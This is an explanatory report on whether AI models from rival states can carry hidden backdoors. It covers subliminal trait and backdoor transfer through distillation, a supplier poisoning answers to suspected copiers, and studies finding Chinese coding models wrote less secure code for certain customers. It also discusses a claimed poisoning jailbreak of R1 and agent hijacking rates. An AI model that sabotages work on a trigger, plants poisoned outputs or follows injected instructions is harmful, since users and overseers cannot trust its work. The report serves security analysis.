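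Zero-knowledge proofs could ease the conflict because they let a supplier prove a statement about a model without revealing anything else. Researchers have used them to prove limits on the size or sparsity of a model's weights, but *ServeGuard* (2026) warns that some hidden payloads would satisfy all of those limits. It proposes proving that hidden channels in the weights are confined relative to a publicly declared monitor. Such a proof would not show that the model is clean, and its value depends on whether the monitor covers the behaviour the buyer is worried about.

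Less demanding certificates are closer to being put into practice. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, suggests that the US government require sites that distribute models to document where they came from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. He also proposes a safety mark for weights, like the one Underwriters Laboratories gives to electrical goods. He accepts that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor. That fairly describes current tools, though no theorem proves it for ordinary open-weight language models. He aims to make poisoning hard enough to deter casual attackers, but the ministry has more to fear from the model's maker, which would supply most of the documents.

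## Does copying a foreign model's answers copy its hidden traits?

A state that distrusts foreign weights can train its own model on a foreign model's answers instead, as Chinese military researchers have done with outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic. Distillation looks safer than downloading the model because the maker's weights never enter the new one, so a backdoor in them should not carry over. The builders can also read all the training data and discard whatever looks suspicious. The interior ministry, for example, could ask a foreign model to score 100,000 old messages and train a domestic model on the scores. If none of those messages contained both the village name and the greeting, the payload would never appear in the training data.

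Since 2025, several teams have found that a student model can learn more than its teacher's answers visibly contain, at least when the two models are closely related. Both reasons assume that it learns only the visible content.

### Learning from numbers

In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in the paper *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to owls and trained a student model on the remaining lists, after which the student preferred owls too. They reported similar results when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when it had a harmful disposition instead of a harmless preference.

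*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that was instructed to love cats and wrote a million number sequences. A student built on the same Qwen model and trained on this output named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the training settings.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested a disposition closer to sabotage. They altered a teacher model's internal activity so that it cheated in a chess environment where it could win only by hacking the game, for instance by overwriting the board position. Students trained on 100,000 of its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the same model before training. Control students, trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher or from teachers altered at random, cheated in at most 7.3 per cent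 of games, so training on numbers does not in itself make a model cheat. Each student played only 64 games, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The researchers trained the chess students on more than the numbers alone. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step, which contain much more information than the one token it picks. A customer of a hosted model usually sees little beyond the text, but anyone who has downloaded a model can read all its probabilities.

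### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it: under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. Let Δ_T be the change in the teacher's weights when it acquired the trait, and Δ_S the change in the student's weights after one small step towards the teacher's outputs. Then

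Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results. A positive total means the student has moved in the teacher's direction. By the theorem, the total can't be negative, whatever the outputs are about.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its answer to a number question is a + b, and its answer to a question about owls is a. The teacher and the student both start with each weight at 0. Training the teacher to favor owls raises its a to 1 and leaves its b at 0, so its answer to both questions is 1. The student is then trained only on the teacher's answer to the number question. Standard training raises both of the student's weights equally until they reach 0.5 and add up to the teacher's answer. This also raises the student's answer about owls from 0 to 0.5.

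Suppose a second student computes its answer about owls differently, as a − b. The same training again raises both weights to 0.5, so the student copies the numbers perfectly, but its answer about owls stays at 0.

The theorem covers one small training step and does not predict how much of a trait will transfer over a full run. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more detailed explanation. A trait often corresponds to a steering vector, a fixed push to the model's internal activity, and a student can learn to imitate that push. In tests of ten traits, the push helped a model predict unrelated text most reliably when the push and the text both came from the same model. Much of the signal therefore seems to depend on one particular model's internal layout.

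### How firm is the limit?

A state that trained its own base model from scratch would not share starting weights with a foreign teacher. Cloud and colleagues' results were reassuring for such a state, because the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with a skill. They taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same base improved from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent accuracy at letter counting. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5 per cent, almost the same as its control, though it could reach 80.9 per cent when taught letter counting directly.

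Other experiments have found some transfer between unrelated models. A Llama student trained on a million sequences from the cat-loving teacher named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic test, using small models with known training histories. They counted how often a student favoured its teacher's animal more than every control student did. Among Pythia models, this happened in 97 per cent of runs when teacher and student started as the same model, and in 19 per cent when they differed in both starting weights and training-data order. Between Pythia and a different architecture, OLMo, it happened in 14 per cent.

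The effect was also much smaller when the models were not identical. In the runs that beat the controls, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points for identical models, 0.8 points for unrelated Pythia models and 2.5 points across architectures. But the largest rise between unrelated Pythia models was 61.1 points, so someone copying a foreign model cannot assume the effect will be small. Most of these models had only 160 million weights, so the pattern may not hold in current models.

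Number sequences may also be a poor guide because a state would mostly copy ordinary language. Tang and colleagues cite two teams that passed preferences between model families through filtered natural-language text. They point out that language can carry more kinds of meaning than number sequences, so the filters may have missed hints that a more careful reader would find. A state would have to worry about the transfer whether or not the text contained such hints.

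One commercial test was more encouraging. CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models, trained a student on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and expected it to inherit some of the teacher's censorship. According to Semafor's *Exclusive: Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed, while the student described "internment-type facilities". CTGT has a commercial interest in showing that distillation is safe. Its test also concerned an open bias, so it provides little evidence about behaviour that appears only when triggered.

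### Can a backdoor pass without its trigger?

A preference can slightly change a model's output on almost any prompt, but a backdoor is supposed to change nothing until its trigger appears. A student model should therefore be less likely to learn a backdoor from ordinary answers. Three teams have tested this by training students on material that was meant to be free of the backdoor's behaviour. The last column shows how often the students produced the payload when later given the trigger.

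| Experiment | Payload | What the student learned from | Success rate in students (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues, six existing backdoors | Answering harmful requests | Probabilities | 0.7–5.7 |
| De Muri and colleagues, backdoors designed to transfer | Answering harmful requests, among others | Probabilities | Up to about 60 |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Refusing to answer | Text, 3,000 examples | 0–5.5 |
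| Mansurov and colleagues | Refusing to answer | Probabilities, 3,000 ordinary questions | 6.5–85.5 |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Answering in French | Probabilities, 90,000 number sequences | 23.5 on average |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Answering in French | Text, 4.5 million number sequences | 8.5 at the end of training |

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that existing backdoors mostly did not transfer through distillation, because their triggers rarely appeared in the training data. The researchers then designed backdoors around the data a copier was likely to use, and these transferred well, often even when the copier used different data from what the attacker had expected. Students of a clean teacher also answered about 10 per cent of harmful requests, so the backdoor may not explain the whole 60 per cent figure, but most of the difference must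 come from it.

Students can pick up far more of a teacher's hidden behaviour from its probabilities than from its text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that students trained on text refused 1.72 per cent of prompts containing a trigger, slightly fewer than the 2.19 per cent for models with no distillation. Students trained on the same teachers' probabilities refused as many as 85.5 per cent. The researchers ran most of these tests only once, but the gap appeared in both model families they tried.

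The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence. The students copied the backdoor but worded their refusals differently, so a search for the original sentence found no successful attacks in any of them. An examiner who searched a domestic model for the foreign model's known payload could miss a copied backdoor for the same reason.

Text alone can carry a backdoor if there is enough of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. A student model trained only on numbers the teacher generated first gave a French answer to a prompt with a woman's name after about 3.4 million examples, and never gave one for a man's name. Its rate of French answers to women's names was unstable, reaching 17 per cent shortly before the end of training and then falling by half. Mansurov and colleagues used less than a thousandth as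 much material, which may explain why their students learned nothing from text.

In the main tests by all three teams, the teacher and the student came from the same model family. Dubiński and colleagues tested transfer to another maker's model using letter counting rather than the backdoor. These experiments therefore don't measure the risk of a backdoor transferring to a student with a separate origin, although the weak transfer of simple preferences suggests that the risk is low.

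The ministry in the example would train a model with a different base on 100,000 scores, which are text. On this evidence, the village-name backdoor would be very unlikely to pass to the new model by accident. The ministry could raise that risk by downloading the foreign model and training on its probabilities to learn more efficiently. Downloading the model would keep the ministry's messages from the supplier, but backdoors have transferred most easily through training on probabilities.

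### When the supplier notices

A supplier could also deliberately alter its answers if it recognised that someone was copying them. At least one American company claims it can recognise copiers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the year before. Both OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress. Semafor's brief report includes no reply from the three companies.

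On 12 October Anthropic accused a fourth company, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, of distilling Claude while developing the GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Chinese government has rejected the American claims about distillation in general. It threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the claims as a pretext to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

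Another of Anthropic's October claims matters more for sabotage. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's allegation that queries to Moonshot's Kimi models went to Claude, including a PLA-linked request for analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance. If this is true, someone who thought they were using a Chinese model was getting answers from an American one. Anthropic could have changed those answers as Claude generated them, without any backdoor or distillation.

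The same October post, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), claims that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The methods mainly protect Claude's written reasoning, which is more useful for training than its final answers. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes them in more detail:

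- Some newer models no longer let recently created accounts change certain earlier parts of a conversation, and older models can no longer read the newer models' reasoning.
- Two classifiers look for requests that try to extract the reasoning and block them.
- Anthropic links suspicious accounts by their wording, payment methods and timing, and has banned tens of thousands of them, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign.
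- Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks.

These measures restrict what a copier can collect or make collecting it more expensive, but none of them plants any behaviour in the copier's model. KultureGeek adds that Anthropic measured the reduction itself, without an independent audit, and only on its own platform. Copiers may have moved to other suppliers, and Tom's Hardware reports that some buy logs of conversations from legitimate accounts.

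A company that fed altered answers to suspected copiers would have little reason to announce it, because the copiers would then discard them. The method would also avoid the main limit on subliminal learning, because a student trained on altered answers learns from their content and does not need to share weights with its teacher. This is data poisoning by the supplier, who could put both the trigger and the payload in the answers. The agent experiments described earlier suggest that a hundred well-chosen examples can be enough.

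A supplier that sabotaged its answers to suspected copiers would risk harming honest customers. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. At that rate, a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day could mistake up to 10,000 of them for copying. Blocking honest customers would annoy them, but secretly giving them sabotaged code or a false analysis could ruin the supplier's reputation. A copier who bought logs from ordinary users would also receive mostly clean answers, because those users would not look suspicious.

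The ministry would be an easier target than most copiers because its requests would reveal its purpose. A supplier that saw 100,000 police messages sent for scoring could lower the scores of those that mentioned a certain group. If it altered 250 scores and analysts rechecked a random 1,000, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one altered score. But if they recognised only one alteration in ten as an error, their chance of noticing any would fall to about 22 per cent. The ministry could do much better by comparing all the new scores with the grades its analysts had already given, and looking for groups of messages that the foreign model consistently ranked lower.

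### Domestic models with foreign ancestors

Using a different base model offers protection only if the base really is different, and a model's name or nationality is a poor guide to that. A Stanford analysis covered in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* found that 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Configuration files revealed the DeepSeek origins of Rakuten AI 3.0, but a developer can edit such files.

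The American networking company Cisco has released the Model Provenance Kit, a tool that tests whether two models have a common origin. As Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains, the tool first compares the models' designs and, if that is inconclusive, compares patterns in their weights. One of these patterns is the arrangement of the numbers that represent each token, which is unique to a training run and survives fine-tuning. A foreign model that a developer had relabelled and retrained would therefore probably still be recognisable.

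In *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, Townsend (2026) reports Cisco's finding that a country-of-origin label can obscure which models a product depends on and what behaviour it has inherited from them. For example, Cursor's coding model would be labelled American even though it is based on Kimi.

The kit classifies two models as related if their design specifications are identical, so it could wrongly link a foreign model to a domestic one that engineers had trained from scratch to the same design. It can compare weights only if the examiner has them for both models, which excludes a hosted model whose maker keeps them private. A student that learned only from a foreign model's answers shares none of its weights, so it could pass the test even if the supplier had poisoned every answer it learned from.

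For a state that plans to distil, the most useful check is whether the teacher and the student are built on the same base model. Suppose a contractor offers the ministry a "national" model that is really a retrained Qwen, then improves it with answers from a Chinese police-analysis model also built on Qwen. The ministry would be running Chinese weights, with any backdoor already in them, while believing it had only copied some answers into a domestic model. The student would also share a base model with its teacher, which is when subliminal learning is most likely.

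## Has a planted backdoor been found in a released model?

As of late October 2026, nobody has publicly shown that the maker of a major AI model planted a backdoor in it. Viola Zhou reached this conclusion about Chinese models in a report for the news site Rest of World. The trade newsletter Shopifreaks relayed her report on 5 August in *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). The newest relevant study, published on 21 October, does not change the conclusion.

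The lack of public reports is weaker evidence than it seems that released models have no planted backdoors. An intelligence service that found one in a rival's model might keep quiet in order to use the trigger itself. Current scanners would also miss many backdoors.

The closest public evidence comes from three security companies, which found that Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain customers. That resembles a backdoor, because an apparently irrelevant detail makes the output worse. But a backdoor is deliberate by definition, and none of the three studies shows that anyone intended the effect.

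### DeepSeek-R1 and customers in Tibet

The earliest of the three is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography, and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer. One description was "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and another was blank. It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. It ran the downloaded weights directly, so the filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the results.

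R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time with no description of the customer, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of about 8 percentage points, or a relative increase of roughly 43 per cent. CrowdStrike's headline figure of "up to 50%" is a generous description of this relative increase.

The Tibet example changes both the type of system and its location. Code for industrial control systems may be less secure wherever the system is, so the fairest comparison would be with a prompt that mentions an industrial control system but no location. CrowdStrike tested that prompt but published only the comparison with the blank prompt.

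Each description received 250 responses, so the difference is about 20 vulnerable responses (68 against 47 or 48). On a simple test that treats the responses as independent, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in 100. CrowdStrike tested 120 descriptions besides the blank one, so chance would produce three or four such gaps even if the customer made no difference. CrowdStrike calls several of its results statistically significant but doesn't give the calculations or mention a correction for testing so many descriptions. The better evidence is that the significant results included Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet. Beijing censors all three subjects, so they are unlikely to have appeared together by chance.

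Another language model judged whether the code was secure. CrowdStrike compared its judgements with a person's scores for 85 responses and found that it identified vulnerable code correctly 91 per cent of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would not create a difference between customers, but a bias might if the judge marked code more harshly when the code itself mentioned Uyghurs or Tibet.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. It produced a working site with sign-up forms and an administrators' page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35 per cent stored passwords with weak protection or none. R1's website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

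### Booz Allen's 130 per cent

In May 2026, the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton compared four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) with the American Claude Opus 4.6 in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). When the prompt named a US government agency as the customer, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130 per cent higher than when it named no customer. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20 and 5 per cent, Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 per cent.

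Booz Allen attributes the 130 per cent to a "U.S. government persona", but the persona was only a short phrase added to the prompt. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* describes separate tests with fuller personas, including an engineer at an American defence contractor with strict security rules, but the headline figure doesn't come from those tests.

The design had some good controls. Booz Allen scored each piece of code by several methods and included harmless customers such as a restaurant and a hobby photographer, as well as a Chinese central government agency. But the published comparison sets American agencies only against an unnamed customer, so readers can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for American agencies in particular, for any government, or for any customer the prompt describes.

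Booz Allen also scored only 1,016 runs for vulnerabilities, although its main report gives more than 2,800 trials and its appendix gives 3,389 runs. If the scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions, each model would have had seven or eight per description. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the important comparisons probably had more, but it gives no confidence intervals or significance tests.

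It attributes the missing scores to refusals, which could also skew the comparison. If a model refuses some requests for one customer but accepts them for another, the code it writes for each may cover different tasks. One customer's code can then look less secure simply because the tasks were harder.

Booz Allen handled the refusals themselves more carefully, although its account of them is inconsistent. It wrote requests for tools to help US agencies against China, and matched most of them with an identical request about Russia. This is a sensible way to check whether a model refuses military work in general or only work against China. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases. That conflicts with Booz Allen's average refusal rates for the China-related tasks, which Help Net Security's *The security questions around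 Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* gives as 8 per cent for DeepSeek, 32 for Kimi, 54 for Qwen and 80 for MiniMax.

Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws intentionally and that it did not see the models insert backdoors into the code. It calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. Its recommendations are much bolder and include banning the Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure.

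### The 19 per cent figure

In October 2026 the trade publication SecurityWeek reported a much smaller effect in the same model, with Qwen3-Coder's code 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor (Arghire, 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*).

The figure comes from Hirundo, a company that alters AI models to remove unwanted behaviour. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo asked for the same application for an American and for a Chinese defence contractor. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that 70 per cent of the American contractor's applications were vulnerable, compared with 59 per cent of the Chinese contractor's. The difference is 11 percentage points, or 19 per cent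 in relative terms.

Hirundo's 19 per cent and Booz Allen's 130 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. Booz Allen used a score that rises with the number and severity of the flaws found and has no upper limit. Hirundo counted the share of applications that an attacker could get into, which can't exceed 100 per cent, so it could not have risen by 130 per cent from 59 per cent.

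| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-Coder |
| Customers compared | None stated; industrial control system in Tibet | None stated; US government agency | Chinese defence contractor; US defence contractor |
| Measure | Share of responses with vulnerable code | Vulnerability score | Share of applications that could be hacked |
| Result | 19 per cent rose to 27.2 | Score rose by 130 per cent | 59 per cent against 70 |
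| What the company sells | Security software | AI testing and government technology | Changes to AI models |

Hirundo's main comparison is the best controlled of the three, since both customers are defence contractors and only the country differs. The strength of its evidence depends on the number of applications. With 50 applications per contractor, chance could easily produce a gap of 11 points. A tester would need about 300 per contractor to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

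Luria also reports that applications for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets, and that the American contractor's applications were still 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's when the prompt asked for secure code. The earlier 19 per cent figure compared the contractor with a Chinese customer, so the rise to 27 per cent does not show that asking for secure code made matters worse.

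Hirundo then altered the model to remove what it calls "CCP alignment", meaning training in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. All three gaps disappeared, and the altered model produced working applications for ten other coding tasks as often as the original. Hirundo has released the altered model and sells this kind of alteration, so it had a commercial reason to find both a problem and a fix.

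CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo all profit from worries about AI security, and no two of them have run the same test on the same model. Booz Allen borrowed a good deal of CrowdStrike's design, including the wording of the system prompt (the standing instruction given before a user's request) and a task about PayPal payments, so a weakness in that design could affect both studies. Still, Booz Allen and Hirundo used different measures on Qwen3-Coder, and both found that it wrote worse code for American customers. A university laboratory with no product to sell could settle much of this fairly cheaply, because the weights of both R1 and Qwen3-Coder are public.

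Chinese and Western models both write insecure code even when the prompt doesn't mention politics. The security company Veracode found flaws in 38 per cent of cases when it tested 18 models in autumn 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. Veracode's summer report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max last, but two other Chinese models, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5, beat several Western ones. An American contractor that used Qwen3-Coder would get mostly vulnerable applications even if the model produced the same code for a Chinese contractor.

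### An outsider's claim to have poisoned R1

A security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claims to have planted a backdoor in R1, a model released by DeepSeek, without working for the company. According to Banerjee and Aarne, he placed malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne treat the case as evidence that such attacks are already happening outside laboratories.

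If the account is right, an outsider has planted a backdoor, and the answer at the start of this section holds only for model makers. The account is plausible because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor. But Banerjee and Aarne's source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence comes from the person who claims the success.

Independent proof would require evidence of three things. The first is that DeepSeek's training data contained the text, which outsiders cannot check because DeepSeek has not published it. The second is that the model learned the behaviour from the text in training, since a chatbot with web search could instead find the text online during the conversation. The third is that the phrase works better on R1 than on models not trained on the text, because many prompts get past a model's restrictions without any poisoning.

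Even a confirmed case would be of limited use to a saboteur, because the payload lifts the maker's restrictions rather than turning the model against its user. But a confirmed case would show that an outsider's text can survive a real developer's filtering and post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate.

### The hidden function in Claude Code

The best-documented case of concealed behaviour aimed at one country's users involves an American product, Anthropic's Claude Code, but the behaviour was not in a model's weights. Programmers install Claude Code on their own computers, and it sends their requests to the hosted Claude models. Charter97's *Китай бьет тревогу по поводу западного искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian translation of an article in *The National Interest*, reports that China's national vulnerability database, the NVDB, declared Claude Code a potential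 threat. The NVDB found that the program could send some user data to outside servers without the user's consent.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the Chinese authorities were "not wrong" and that one version of Claude Code did contain a mechanism that could identify users in China and quietly insert markers into the system prompt. Anthropic said the mechanism was a measure against unauthorised use of its service. After the warning, several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, banned Claude Code from their corporate networks.

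Anthropic's explanation is credible because the company had already accused Chinese developers of copying Claude. The function is still not harmless, because users did not know the program was marking them and a government could use the same mechanism to pick out people from a particular country.

The function is structured much like a backdoor, with a user in China as the trigger and a hidden marker as the payload. But Anthropic's engineers wrote it as ordinary code, so a specialist could find it by reverse-engineering the program and the company could delete it in an update.

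The reported payload only identified users, and nobody has shown that Claude gave marked users worse answers. But the marker could make selective sabotage easier, because the supplier could use it to choose which customers to mislead.

### Telling intent from a side effect

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggests the insecure code is instead a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a model trained to comply may associate words such as "Falun Gong" with bad things in general. It might then respond to those words with worse work of every kind, including code.

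CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the training. In the best-known experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. CrowdStrike suggests the reverse, that training on political topics affected the model's code, but did not test this.

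There is good evidence that Chinese models have had some political training. R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases it planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then replied only that it could not help. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, cites research by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara that similarly found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's reasoning but not in its answers. It also cites the China Media Project, which got Qwen3 to output a set of rules for questions about China, such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive."

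Censorship training explains the results for Falun Gong and Tibet better than the results for American customers, because a US government agency is not a forbidden subject in China. The models may have absorbed a hostile picture of the American government and military from Chinese text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies which found that government control of the media already influences models' output through their training data. This can happen without the developer intending it. American models may be affected too. Fortune (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict speech as they were for freer ones. But those findings concern political answers, and are only weak evidence that the same influence would lead a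 model to write insecure code.

Backdoors planted in laboratories tend to work almost every time the trigger appears. R1's code got worse in only about 8 more cases in 100, and it did so in response to several related political subjects, which looks more like a general association than a precise trigger. "Tibet" would also be a careless choice of trigger, since politically sensitive words are among the first things a foreign tester tries.

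A weak effect does not rule out sabotage, however, because a patient saboteur might want the effect to be small. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2028 scenario in which Chinese operatives poison an American coding model so that it adds subtle bugs only when it detects signs of American software. The operatives keep the number of bugs within the normal range for AI-written code. They could also require a second trigger, such as a company's name, so that the developer's own tests would not activate the behaviour. If a maker had done something similar to Qwen3-Coder, the first sign might well be a modest statistical gap like Hirundo's.

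Varying the customer systematically could reveal more. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both included the Islamic State among the customers in their tests, but neither published that result separately. If a model wrote equally bad code for the Islamic State and for Uyghur groups, it would probably be responding to negative associations it had learned for both, rather than serving Beijing's interests.

A state that planted a backdoor would probably want working code with a flaw that it knew how to find and others did not. R1's code for a Tibetan financial institution contained passwords or keys written directly into the program, but it was not valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use, so it would not run and an attacker would have nothing to break into. The unlocked administrators' page on the Uyghur website would be more useful, and Chinese intelligence presumably has an interest in such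 sites, but any criminal could use it too.

The flaws Booz Allen reported fit that description somewhat better, because it says standard security scanners missed many of them, but scanners can miss ordinary mistakes too. It would be more suspicious if the same unusual flaw kept appearing for American customers and almost never for others. That would suggest someone had taught the model that flaw, because a general loss of quality should produce many different flaws.

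One of Booz Allen's examples shows how code quality might fall without anyone planning it. When MiniMax M2.5 was asked for air-defense software, its reasoning cited a rule against helping with military work and went back and forth on whether to refuse, but the model then wrote the code anyway. The code was worse than usual and tried to load six software packages that did not exist. The rule, as quoted in the reasoning, covered military work in general and did not mention the United States.

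Hirundo's alteration of Qwen3-Coder comes closest to testing what caused the security gaps. If removing the political training also removed the gaps, the two were probably connected, as the side-effect explanation predicts. But the alteration might also have erased a separately planted backdoor. The result would be stronger evidence of a connection if the gaps had survived a similar amount of retraining on something unrelated to politics.

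The reverse experiment would be more informative. Researchers could take a model from a maker with no motive to harm Tibetans or Americans, train it only to avoid the subjects that Beijing censors, and then repeat CrowdStrike's tests. If the model then wrote less secure code for Tibetan customers, that would show that censorship training can cause the effect, though not that it did so at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

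The maker's training records could settle whether a backdoor was planted if they contained examples pairing American customers with insecure code. An employee could also testify that someone had ordered such examples. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so the supplier state may have access to records that the adopting state will never see.

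Witnesses may be just as hard to find. Many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no policies to protect whistleblowers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. One of them, Z.ai, published a list of software vulnerabilities its model had found, then removed the list and said future findings would go through state databases. An engineer who knew about a planted backdoor would have no safe way to report it, so any testimony would most likely come from a leak or a defector.

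## What do US and Chinese officials say about each other's models?

Governments can learn things about a model that outside testers cannot, because they have intelligence services and can sometimes force a company to open its records. US and Chinese officials have warned about each other's AI and acted on those warnings. But most of what they have published is about where users' data goes, what a model refuses to discuss and who will dominate the market. Neither government has publicly described a trigger or a payload in any model.

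### American tests of DeepSeek

US agencies began banning DeepSeek before the tests. According to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*, the Pentagon's information systems agency first blocked it on 28 January 2025, the month in which DeepSeek released R1. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred DeepSeek from government devices. That April, members of Congress alleged in the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that DeepSeek's app sent data to China and made its users less secure, and that its model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". The censorship is covert only in that the model does not announce it, and an evaluator can find it by asking about forbidden subjects.

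The most detailed official evidence came in September 2025 from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique meant to get past a model's restrictions, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

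A third test measured hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

Anyone can exploit weaknesses like these, including criminals and China's own adversaries, so they would make a poor secret weapon for the supplier state. They still matter to the hypothetical interior ministry, because its model reads messages written by the people the ministry is watching. Without any backdoor, a sender could include an instruction to give the message a low score. CAISI tested agents carrying out tasks, not models scoring messages, so its figures do not show how often this would work.

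CAISI's duties include assessing security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. That is broad enough to include backdoors, but none of the findings NIST announced about DeepSeek's models is about planted behaviour. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, nevertheless said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is also responsible for advancing American leadership in AI, which gives it an interest in the outcome. But its results are easier to trust than most official claims, because anyone can download the same models and repeat much of the work.

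### The order against DeepSeek

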